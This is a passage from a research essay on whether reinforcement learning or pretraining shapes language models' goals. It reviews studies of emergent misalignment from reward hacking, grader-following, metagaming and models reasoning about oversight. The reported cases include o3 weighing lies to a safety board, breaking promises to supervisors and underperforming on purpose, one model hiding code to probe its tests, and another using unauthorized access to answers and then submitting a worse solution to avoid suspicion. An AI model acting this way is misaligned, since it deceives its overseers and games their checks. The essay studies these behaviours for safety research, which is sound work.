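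Rounding causes part of this sparsity. Developers usually store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which rounds away changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that RL computes a change for nearly every weight at each training step. Because RL runs use small updates to stay stable, most of these changes are lost to rounding. According to the same paper, the sparsity disappears when researchers train entirely in 32-bit precision.

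*The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding exaggerates a real pattern. It found that RL changed the weights that contribute most to the main structure of each matrix in the pretrained network less often than chance would predict. On this account, RL tends to preserve the structure that pretraining built. But this may hold only for short runs. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) followed a model through RL and found that the share of changed weights gradually grew, so an RL run as large as pretraining might not leave 86% of the weights unchanged.

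Another way to measure the size of a change is by how simple it is. Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, and the change to a matrix has low rank if a few patterns are enough to describe it. At rank 1, every row of the change is a multiple of the same row. A popular method called LoRA freezes the original weights and trains only a low-rank addition to them. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a rank-1 addition has about 3 million parameters, or 0.04% of the total.

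Thinking Machines found that this was enough for RL. On two sets of maths problems, rank-1 training reached the same peak score as training every weight. In a larger experiment with a different model and harder problems, low-rank and full training followed almost the same course, and both led the model to backtrack and check its own work. The company had expected this from the information argument. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the scores carried at most 320,000 bits, and the addition had nearly ten times that many parameters. LoRA does worse than full training, though, on very large datasets like those in pretraining.

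However, RL doesn't produce low-rank changes when left unrestricted. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) helps reconcile the two results. It splits the change that RL makes into components and finds that the leading one accounts for most of the improvement in reasoning, although the others make up almost all of the change by size. The leading component is so small that it has to be scaled up before it works alone. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) also finds that rank-1 and rank-4 training perform strongly, and that allowing a higher rank doesn't proportionally broaden the useful change.

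Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by adjusting just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Fixed random matrices spread these numbers across the network, along directions taken from the pretrained weights. The model's score on grade-school maths rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers reached 83%.

The headline gain is probably overstated. The same paper's table of harder tests lists the untrained model at 88.2% on grade-school maths, which would make the improvement less than four points. The harder tests are more informative. Across six maths benchmarks, training 13 parameters raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion. Training 196 parameters produced 87% of the full gain. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in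 pretraining, and Llama models needed more parameters to do as well.

Twenty-six bytes is 208 bits, about ten times the number needed to choose among a million options. Building much new mathematical skill from so little information would be hard, so most of the skill must already have been in the model. A small change to the weights is also poor evidence of a small influence, since a developer who looked only at how many weights had changed would have missed most of RL's effect on this model's maths scores.

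### How far RL moves behavior

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured changes in behavior more directly, using KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probability to every output and grows as the probabilities diverge. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use, with either RL or supervised fine-tuning, and repeated this with dozens of settings. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. The RL runs used a pass-or-fail reward with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

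At the same score on the new task, the models trained with RL had forgotten much less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. Their results on older benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding barely changed, while the fine-tuned models often lost old skills as they gained the new one. KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot, whichever method had trained it. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. The size and sparsity of the weight changes didn't predict forgetting consistently, which is another reason not to use them to measure influence.

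The image experiment shows why RL stays close to the original model. The network was shown a handwritten digit and could answer with any digit that matched it in being even or odd. RL accepted whichever correct digit the network already preferred. Supervised fine-tuning taught it one arbitrary set of correct labels, so it had to abandon preferences that were also correct. When Shenfeld and colleagues instead fine-tuned the network on the correct labels closest to its existing preferences, it forgot even less than with RL.

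RL can only reinforce outputs that the model already produces with some probability, and it puts no pressure on habits that don't affect the score, so those habits are likely to stay as earlier training left them. This is a real objection to the claim that a larger share of compute means a larger influence, because more RL on the same kind of task would mostly add pressure on behavior that the reward already affects.

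But the closest solution that earns a high reward may be far from the starting model, or undesirable. If honest answers score badly, the nearest high-scoring policy is a dishonest one. Shenfeld and colleagues trained small models on single tasks, and most of their older benchmarks tested what the models could do, so their results are weak evidence about character. They also compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, and no one has run the equivalent experiment with as much RL as pretraining.

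Their comparison does undercut the idea that the stage with more compute has more influence. R1's fine-tuning examples came to about 4 billion tokens, far fewer than the model generated in RL. Yet in these experiments, and in those of Mukherjee and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning changed models more than RL did.

### New abilities or old ones

If RL is mostly elicitation, drawing out what a model could already do, then pretraining keeps a large influence however much compute RL uses. Researchers often test for elicitation with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each try:

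pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt. After RL, it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. RL has raised the single-attempt score from 5% to 60%. With 18 attempts per problem, the base model also solves about 60%, and with 64 it solves 96%, while the RL model stays at 60%. In this example, RL made the model far more reliable, but it also lost solutions that the base model could sometimes find.

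According to Shen and colleagues, Yue and colleagues (2025) saw base models catch up in this way and concluded that RL mainly sharpens reasoning patterns the base model already prefers. Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue instead that RL combines skills from pretraining into new ones. Sun and colleagues (2025) report both, with sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others.

The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues suggest why the results conflict. The researchers compared the probability of individual moves before and after RL, which is much harder to do with arguments in ordinary language. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes strengthened correct moves that the model had almost never made, but it also strengthened wrong ones. This fits their finding that RL raised scores on the first attempt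 but did little to raise the larger models' scores when they had 16 attempts.

A high pass@k is also weaker evidence of ability than it seems. Answers on the AIME maths competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 400 random guesses at a problem have about a one-in-three chance of including the right answer. A base model that catches up after hundreds of attempts may be getting some of its answers by flawed reasoning or luck. RL could therefore have added some abilities that the base model only appeared to have already.

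"Nearly absent" is not a fixed limit either. An output with a probability of one in 10,000 is unlikely to appear in a hundred attempts but almost certain to appear in 100,000. Once it has earned a reward, RL makes it more common, and the model can then find outputs that were previously too rare to reach. After ten such steps, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance from the step before, the model would be doing something its base model would do once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is too rare for any practical pass@k test to detect. More RL can therefore have more influence, as long as each step earns some reward.

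Evidence from other kinds of tasks is also divided. Marks and colleagues cite Guo and others (2025), who found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data. This supports elicitation. But they also cite Donoway and others (2025), who fine-tuned small pretrained models on difficult chess puzzles and found that the models seemed to learn the skill from scratch. Fine-tuning can therefore add abilities, at least in a narrow domain with a small model.

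Game-playing systems are a more extreme example. Marks and colleagues point out that networks with random starting weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through RL, without any human games. Language models have an easier path, because they can reuse what they learned from text. It is unclear whether they would keep doing so under much larger RL runs, and Marks and colleagues expect the case for elicitation to weaken as post-training grows. Their impression is that the behavior of AI assistants didn't become harder to explain in terms of personas during 2025, even though post-training grew substantially. They work with these models, but they give no measurements to support this impression.

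The largest published runs on long tasks don't settle the question either. During RL, MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of software tasks, rose from 58.4% to 72.6%, and the smaller Flash's score rose from 48.7% to 65.7%. Xiaomi reports these scores as an average over three attempts, which would rise whether a model learned to do new tasks or became more reliable at tasks it could already do.

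### From abilities to goals

Most of these experiments measure what a model can do, but the takeover scenarios depend on what it tries to do, which can change independently. A model could learn a new skill through RL and use it only for what its users ask, or it could start using its existing skills for something else without gaining any new ones.

If RL only elicits behavior already present in the base model, that is less reassuring about goals than about abilities. A base model might, for example, portray an AI assistant sabotaging its work in one of every 1,000 continuations. If a flaw in the scoring rewards sabotage, RL could make the assistant do it almost every time. In 3,000 attempts, the base model would have a 95% chance of producing at least one case of sabotage, so a pass@k test with that many attempts would show little difference between the two models. By that standard, RL only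 elicited existing behavior. But people relying on the assistant see its first attempt, where the chance of sabotage has risen from 0.1% to almost 100%.

The influence claim can therefore be true even if RL only sharpens tendencies the model already has. A small RL run can do this if the scores consistently favor the same behavior. The same reasoning makes the goals claim harder to support, because a tendency that RL raises from one time in 1,000 to nearly always is one the model had already learned from text.

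Ability tests also leave out the situations that would reveal a model's goal. A model has reason to solve a maths problem correctly whether it cares about the truth, its score or the user's approval. Observers can tell these motives apart only when they favor different actions, for example when a wrong answer would score higher. A model can therefore improve on every benchmark in this section without anyone learning which of these motives it has.

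## What reinforcement learning has done to models' dispositions

Few studies compare the same model before and after RL in situations that would reveal its motives. Many instead compare a base model with a finished product, which mixes RL's effects with those of fine-tuning. Even a clear difference before and after RL could mean either that RL created a disposition or that it selected one the base model already had.

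### What survives from pretraining

Much of a model's internal structure stays recognizable after post-training. Researchers can see this with sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's internal activity into "features," each of which tends to respond to a particular concept, such as sarcasm or secrecy. Marks and colleagues report that an autoencoder built for a base model usually still works on the post-trained version. They cite a comparison by Minder and others (2025) in which under 1% of the features were specific to the post-trained model.

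The new features often relate to refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions, or the formatting of chats. Refusing is a disposition, so even a few new features can matter a lot. Marks and colleagues also warn that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case current tools would undercount the features that post-training added. These comparisons cover all of post-training, so they can't show which changes came from RL.

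Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant persona itself. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, using five prompts per role. They averaged the network's activity over each role's answers and looked for the main direction in which the roles differed. In all three models, roles such as evaluator and consultant were at one end, and characters such as bards and ghosts were toward the other. The models' normal Assistant behavior was very close to the professional end. The researchers then defined the axis as a simple difference:

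Assistant axis = average activity as the Assistant − average activity in other roles

The researchers ran two tests to see whether the axis exists before post-training. In one, they fed the base version of Gemma answers that the post-trained version had written, and the main directions in the two versions' activity were nearly identical. In the other, they pushed the activity of two base models along the axis while the models completed phrases such as "My job is to". The models then named helpful professions like therapist and consultant more often, and religious callings less often.

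The first test is weaker than it looks, because a base model should represent a ghost's monologue and a consultant's advice differently whether or not it would ever act like an assistant. The second is more convincing because it shows that the direction already represented something like "helpful professional" in the base models. Post-training then seems to have added the association with being an AI. This is good evidence that post-training selected the Assistant from characters the model had learned from text, but it doesn't separate the effects of RL from those of fine-tuning.

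Lu and colleagues also found that post-training ties the model only loosely to this persona. All three models drifted away from the Assistant end in conversations about emotional troubles or the AI's own nature, but stayed near it when helping with coding and writing. Models near that end rarely complied with harmful requests, which is reassuring, but a model acting as a helpful professional could still cut corners to finish a job.

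In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of changing the pretraining text. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One model got ordinary text, and another got text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. One model's documents showed the AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

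The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer before post-training.

| Pretraining text | Questions used to write the synthetic documents | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
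| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The last column is a check on whether the models had simply memorized the right answers. The good examples still helped on new questions, but the bad ones did no harm there.

All four models then went through the same post-training, with fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and training on pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the misaligned answer 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training had included text about well-behaved AIs.

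In the main experiment by Tice and colleagues, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs ended up better behaved than the ordinary model. Marks and colleagues cite the study as evidence that descriptions of malign AIs make the finished assistant worse, but this result doesn't support that part of their claim. Some versions of the experiment that added such documents late in training did produce lasting increases in misalignment.

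The study doesn't test whether RL can outweigh the effects of pretraining. It included no RL on checkable tasks, and the fine-tuning used about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining total. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for toxic content, so little of the training countered what the models had learned about power-seeking AIs. Each condition was also run only once, and the models were tested on choosing between two written answers, which is very different from acting on a long task.

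In another version, the researchers added 500 million tokens of good examples in a short extra stage at the end of base-model training. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned answer 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had received about eleven times as many synthetic tokens spread throughout base-model training. A small amount of late, well-chosen text did almost as much as the larger amount, which counts against the idea that pretraining's effects persist because of its volume. A small amount of RL could also have a large effect.

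### Preferences that appear after post-training

Marks and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its base model differed in how they continued a user's message about a coin flip. In the message, the user offers two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. The text stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. In one example, heads meant a dice problem, which Claude tends to like, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

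The researchers paired each of five liked tasks with each of five disliked ones and swapped heads and tails, for 50 versions. Claude consistently gave a higher probability to the outcome it preferred, while the base model typically gave each outcome about 50%. Claude was predicting the user's words, so post-training had changed more than what it writes as the Assistant.

This is the best evidence from the comparisons with base models that post-training can add a disposition. However, the base model might have been able to portray a character with the same preference, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of RL on tasks from those of Claude's other training. Most people would also prefer solving a dice problem to poisoning a city.

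Selection has better support in work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. Marks and colleagues describe how Betley and others (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, after which the models expressed a desire to harm humans in unrelated conversations. Wang and others (2025) found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active in misaligned versions of the model and that, in pretraining documents, is also active on quotes from morally questionable characters. The model behaved worse when the researchers strengthened this feature and better when they suppressed it.

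If the user asks for insecure code during training, the model learns to write it without becoming broadly misaligned. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. The result fits the idea that training had selected a kind of character, because writing insecure code on request is not a sign of malice. But these experiments used fine-tuning on examples, and RL might work differently.

### Rewarding a model for cheating

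In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and others, 2025), Anthropic tested whether RL can cause the same effect. The researchers told models about possible hacks, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents, and trained them in some of the company's real coding environments. Models that learned to cheat on the coding tasks also became misaligned on unrelated tests. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and others, 2026), prompts that permitted the hack partly prevented this misalignment, though later work found that the method can still lead to undesirable behavior.

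Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic hasn't released the models or the environments. Three researchers at the UK AI Security Institute built an open version, described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). They used two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. The models solved programming problems in an environment with three deliberate loopholes, such as ending the program early in a way that looks like success.

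In one setup, the researchers described the hacks in the prompt and told the models not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat under most training settings. In the other, the researchers trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the hacks, then applied ordinary instruction tuning and RL. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither gpt-oss model did.

The researchers then ran six misalignment tests and averaged the results. These are the scores for the Olmo runs in the second setup, along with the test that contributed most, in which the model can frame a colleague:

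| Run | Average misalignment | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

In the first run, framing a colleague accounts for almost 11 of the 12.8 points. That is alarming, but it looks less like a general change of character. The researchers also gave copies of the models the same RL with the loopholes closed, as controls. The cheating Olmo 32B models were clearly more misaligned than their controls. The difference was less certain for Olmo 7B, partly because its control had also become slightly more misaligned.

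RL did not cause all of the misalignment. The documents alone raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and the larger gpt-oss model before RL began. Anthropic had not seen this in its own model. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompts, the larger gpt-oss model learned to cheat but became less misaligned.

Inoculation prompting, which gives the model permission to cheat, didn't help in this version. The researchers trained Olmo 7B with six different prompts, ranging from one that asked it to hack to one that warned that hacking is misaligned. The model learned to cheat with all six, and inoculation prompts produced the worst results on two of the misalignment tests. This is weak evidence against the method, because the researchers used a training setting that they later found tends to produce less misalignment.

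RL therefore seems able to produce Anthropic's result under some conditions, but it's hard to predict when. Golechha and colleagues show that rewarding cheating can make other bad behavior more common in some models. They don't establish whether RL created that behavior or selected it, though models may have already learned to blame colleagues from the many examples in human writing.

### Reasoning about graders in o3's training

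The most detailed public record of a company's RL run covers OpenAI's o3. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, studied a stretch of RL that was meant to improve o3's abilities and came before any safety training. During that stretch, o3 wrote more often in alignment tests that it might be in such a test, rising from 2% to 20.6% of attempts. OpenAI had not trained it on alignment tests during this period.

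*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studied the same run more closely. The model did not get much better at telling tests from real use when asked to, so training probably changed its tendency to bring the subject up. It also never wrote about being in an alignment test during capability tests.

The researchers use "metagaming" for the wider habit of reasoning about scoring or oversight that the task doesn't mention. In one test, the model filled in a survey privately and then had to give a copy to a safety board. It considered lying to the board, then reasoned that a hidden check might compare the two versions. This kind of reasoning became more common on tests of both alignment and ability. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, which also appeared on a test where the length stayed roughly constant. More recent RL runs at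 OpenAI have shown the same trend.

More metagaming did not reliably mean worse behavior. On the survey test, the rate of misaligned actions started high, fluctuated and ended about where it began. The researchers found no sign of the malicious personas seen in emergent misalignment, even on some of the tests from Anthropic's reward-hacking study. The model also rarely succeeded at reward hacking during this part of its training. RL can therefore increase a model's attention to its grader even when it rarely rewards the model for cheating.

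The model already wrote about alignment tests 2% of the time when RL began, so RL at least amplified an existing tendency. A new use of ordinary English words also seems to have developed during RL. The model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever or whatever was judging it, and the meaning of some terms shifted during training.

Most of these measurements use another model to classify reasoning as metagaming. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical response, questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming. Written reasoning is also incomplete, because a model can take its grader into account without mentioning it.

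That makes it hard to tell what later training changed. The table compares the model near the end of this RL with the version of o3 that OpenAI released after further training, including safety training:

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to fix an impossible coding problem | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |
| Told that a high score would block its release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
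| Under pressure to falsify a safety log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

Misaligned actions nearly disappeared on the last test, so the effects of this RL were not permanent in every situation. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it. Both problems got worse on the second test.

The order of training may matter too. In an online comment, Højmark described a model that was given more capabilities training after training against scheming. It seemed to reason more explicitly about how to get a good score. On a test of deliberate underperformance, it often concluded that the evaluators wanted it to do badly, and did so. Safety training may have the opposite effect. A reader of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* noticed that the released o3 scored lower than two other checkpoints and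 suggested safety training as the likely reason.

### Following the grader against the developer

A model that thinks about its grader may still do what its developers want. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this by changing what models believed about the grader. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behavior depends on those beliefs.

The method needs two copies of a model. The researchers fine-tune one on thousands of invented documents in which OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The other copy gets documents with the preferences reversed. Both kinds of quotation mark work equally well, so if each copy tends to use the kind it thinks the grader prefers, the grader has more influence than the leadership. The size of the effect is:

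gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

R₁ is how often a copy uses single quotation marks when it believes the grader wants them and the leadership doesn't. R₂ is how often the other copy uses them when it believes the leadership wants them and the grader doesn't. If R₁ is higher than R₂, the gap is positive, which means the model follows the grader's preference over the leadership's. Using logits makes it possible to compare habits that start out common with ones that start out rare.

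The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It correctly identified those favoring the grader or the leadership. For a model meant to please users, it worked on simple coding tasks but not on three other tests, where the model leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible, but the result leaves some doubt about the method.

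They then applied it to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities RL, using three coding habits and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. They fine-tuned 36 models per checkpoint and ran them on 14 coding tests. On average, the gap in favor of the grader over each of the other three parties grew during RL. The gaps among those three changed much less.

Later checkpoints might have absorbed the documents better, but that should have widened the other gaps too. The researchers checked several explanations of this kind and found none that accounted for the result. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and smaller or uncertain on the other two.

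A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can only finish its task by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and the leadership demands honesty. The other set reverses this. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task done | Grader wants honesty |
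|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise were about twice as high when it thought the grader wanted the task done, and the late checkpoint's were about 68 times as high. The gap was also much larger for the late checkpoint on the test that involves falsifying a log.

The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it saw any of the documents. Its behavior changed much more when it learned that the grader would reward honesty. It then mostly kept its promise, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task done. So RL had not given the model a general preference for dishonesty. Its honesty depended on what it thought the grader would reward, which is a problem if the grader is wrong or absent.

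This is the closest anyone has come to directly testing the influence claim. The researchers ran the same tests at several points in one RL run, and later checkpoints sided with the grader more. But pretraining was already complete, so the amount of RL and its share of compute rose together, and the experiment can't show which of them matters. It also covers only one run of one model before safety training, mostly on coding tasks.

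The evidence for the goals claim is weaker. Reward-seeking resembles one of the goals that Kokotajlo considered for Agent-3, but the definition doesn't distinguish pursuing the grader's approval for its own sake from pursuing it for some other purpose. The early checkpoint already sided with the grader a little, so the study mostly shows RL strengthening an existing disposition. It is unclear whether the base model had this disposition, because even the early checkpoint had been through some RL.

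Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat through RL. In gpt-oss-120b, learning to cheat raised the average shift toward the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it raised the shift only from 2 to 15. Both increases suggest that RL which rewards cheating makes a model more responsive to its grader in general, but the starting model makes a large difference. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b was more than twice as responsive to the grader as Kimi was after learning to cheat.

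### Cheating by models in 2026

Højmark and colleagues collect several cases of newer models tailoring their behavior to the grader. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, tested it on a set of tasks. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would score it. METR detected cheating more often in it than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

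This looks like a strong drive to score well on the task at hand. The result is weak evidence about which training phase produced the drive, because METR tested a finished model and had no base model or earlier checkpoint to compare it with. The count includes only the cheating that METR detected.

In one case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos got unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. This required it to think about how a human would react, which it could easily have learned to do from text. RL may have made it more willing to use that knowledge, but we can't tell from this incident alone.

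Measurements taken during training are more informative. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and, in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, found signs that the model was aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned. In Claude Fable 5, internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to hack, and the difference grew as training went on. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its reward fell.

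Fable 5 therefore got some of its reward by keeping track of the grader, so RL would tend to strengthen that habit directly. The model's idea of a grader could still have come from training text about teachers and examiners.

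## How goals would form if pretraining stays dominant

RL strengthened o3's tendency to follow its grader, but the experiments couldn't show where the motive behind it came from. Researchers who try to predict the goals of future AIs tend to explain the origin of those goals in one of three ways. Some think an AI's goals belong to a character the model learned from text, so later training only chooses and refines that character (the persona account). Others expect training to start from such a character and change it until it no longer resembles anyone in the text (the distortion account). A third group thinks enough RL builds machinery for pursuing goals that never belonged to a character (the new-agency account). If pretraining stays dominant, characters from text will remain the main source of motives, however much compute RL uses.

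### Goals from a character in the text

To predict the next line of a novel, a base model has to infer what a character with certain beliefs and desires would do. Marks and colleagues argue that this is a general-purpose ability to pursue goals, because the same mechanism produces suitable behavior for almost any set of beliefs and desires. Post-training can produce a goal-directed assistant by adjusting a character the model can already simulate, which should be easier than building a separate system for pursuing goals.

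The training tasks also suit a human-like character. Nearly all post-training consists of conversations between a user and the Assistant, and it rewards answers that a knowledgeable, decent person could plausibly give. Marks and colleagues contrast this with training a model to write strange text that encodes a robot arm's movements, which no character would write. Most agentic tasks in published training recipes, such as fixing software and planning trips, also suit a human-like character because people do these things and write about them.

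Marks and colleagues' last reason is an analogy with evolution. Human arms, bat wings and whale flippers share the same basic bones because evolution adapted a limb their common ancestor already had instead of growing a new one. They expect deep learning to have a similar bias toward reuse. They don't measure how strong the bias is, though it would make sense for a method that makes small changes to existing weights.

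Some behavior is easier to explain by imitation than by reward. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Rewards for playing well would tend to remove this habit, but a model could learn it from human writing, which often shows people panicking and making mistakes. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation markers, it continued the text as if the request were part of a programming file. A model with strong goals of its own might have pursued them there too, but the result is weak evidence against such goals because they could be active only in conversations.

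Two researchers who are very worried about RL accept much of this for current models. One is Evan Hubinger, whose essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) was adapted from a document for his colleagues at Anthropic. He thinks relatively small amounts of RL just pull out a persona the base model already has, and that today's models are largely at that stage.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes (2025) explains why a model trained to imitate people might also acquire human motives. Pretraining directly makes the model more likely to write the word a person wrote in the same context. Humans copy each other less automatically. They might take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and avoid it if someone they despise does. A language model's copying doesn't depend on such attitudes, so the model picks up the habits and desires behind the writing, including ordinary decency,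 along with the words.

Byrnes credits imitation with about 99% of what current models do competently. In his example, which uses partly made-up numbers, a model's chance of writing a difficult proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RL from human or AI feedback, and 30% after RL on checkable problems. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten, or 95%, so even in his own example later training contributes more than 1%. The logarithmic scale also favors pretraining. A user sees the success rate rise from 0.1% to 30%, entirely because of RL.

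Marks and colleagues admit that a massive increase in post-training could weaken their case, because it would give the model more chances to develop ways of pursuing goals outside any persona. They are less sure that the bias toward reuse would fade, which may depend more on the kind of task than on the amount of training. Human characters might stop being useful if the model had to interpret industrial sensors or genomic data, or run equipment in hundreds of factories at once.

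Their impression that personas explained behavior as well in 2025 as before is mildly reassuring about the amount of RL. But the best-known RL tasks of the time were in maths and code, where a human character fits well, so it is weak evidence about stranger tasks.

Text about earlier AIs makes it harder to separate the effects of pretraining from those of RL. Marks and colleagues think information about past chatbots already influences the personas of current ones. Suppose RL teaches one model to tamper with tests, people post examples online, and the next model learns from those examples that AI assistants tamper with tests. The second model would pick up the behavior through pretraining, even though it began in RL.

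The persona account is also hard to disprove. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a realistic character and failing. That may be true, but odd behavior can't count against the account if all of it can be explained as bad acting. Skilled behavior would be a better test. If an agent competently pursued an aim that no person or fictional character would have, such as raising the meaningless score counter in Kokotajlo's example, bad acting couldn't explain it.

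### A character bent by training

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain trains Agent-3 to be helpful, harmless and honest, and at first this works. RL on agentic tasks then changes what those words mean to the model, so that honesty allows convenient turns of phrase and helpfulness justifies some lies. The model starts gathering resources to be a better assistant. Checking whether the resources help takes effort, so it gradually stops checking and wants them for their own sake. By the end of Agent-4's heavier training, the original character is unrecognizable.

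Kokotajlo gives an example of how rewards could distort an AI's character without the AI noticing. The developers' specification tells the AI to act in humanity's best interests, but most of its training consists of coding and research for the company. If the AI concludes that humanity would be better off with slower AI progress and stops work to complain, it completes fewer tasks and scores lower. Training therefore favors any reading of "humanity's best interests" that lets the AI keep working, and the AI can still believe it is following the specification.

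He also expects an AI's goals to vary with the situation. It might chase high scores most of the time and obey the specification only when it clearly forbids something, like a career-minded person who rarely thinks about humanity but would still save a drowning child. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that situation-dependent goals like these would feature prominently in Agent-3's behavior, and his two colleagues gave 90% and 80%. Each of them rated this at least as likely as any single type of goal.

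After Marks and colleagues published their essay in 2026, Kokotajlo asked how their view differed from the one in *AI 2027*. He guessed that the main difference was that RL in the scenario distorts the existing persona rather than switching to a new one. Marks couldn't tell whether the goals in the scenario belonged to the Assistant or to the underlying model. He thought that by the time of Agent-4, the scenario seemed to involve an alien agent separate from the Assistant. Kokotajlo replied that the agent was the Assistant throughout, though he found the term increasingly misleading as RL made the model less like a text predictor.

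Marks then suggested a reading based on the forelimb comparison, in which something descended from the Assistant would remain but look less and less like any character in the pretraining text, just as mammals' forelimbs came to differ from each other and from their ancestor's. Kokotajlo answered, "Yes exactly."

Both of them can therefore accept that training reuses the persona, so evidence of reuse, such as features that carry over from the base model, can't show which of them is right. Reused features can still end up doing something very different, as the bones of an arm do in a bat's wing. They disagree about how far the goals move, and the reasons for expecting reuse don't limit how far that could be.

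In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of misaligned AI, describes something like mild distortion in current models. It attributes their misbehavior to drives, heuristics and motivated reasoning, and doubts that they have coherent misaligned goals. It mainly blames the way RL grades tasks that are hard to check. Character training and inoculation prompting haven't solved the problem in practice, which suggests that a good persona isn't enough when RL keeps rewarding behavior that conflicts with it.

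The distortion account would be less plausible if characters usually changed in jumps. Models trained to write insecure code became broadly malicious, which looks more like a switch to another character than a gradual change in the original one. But those models were fine-tuned on examples rather than trained with RL. During its RL training, o3 changed more gradually and showed no sign of a malicious persona, so distortion fits that run best of the three accounts.

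### Agency built by reinforcement learning

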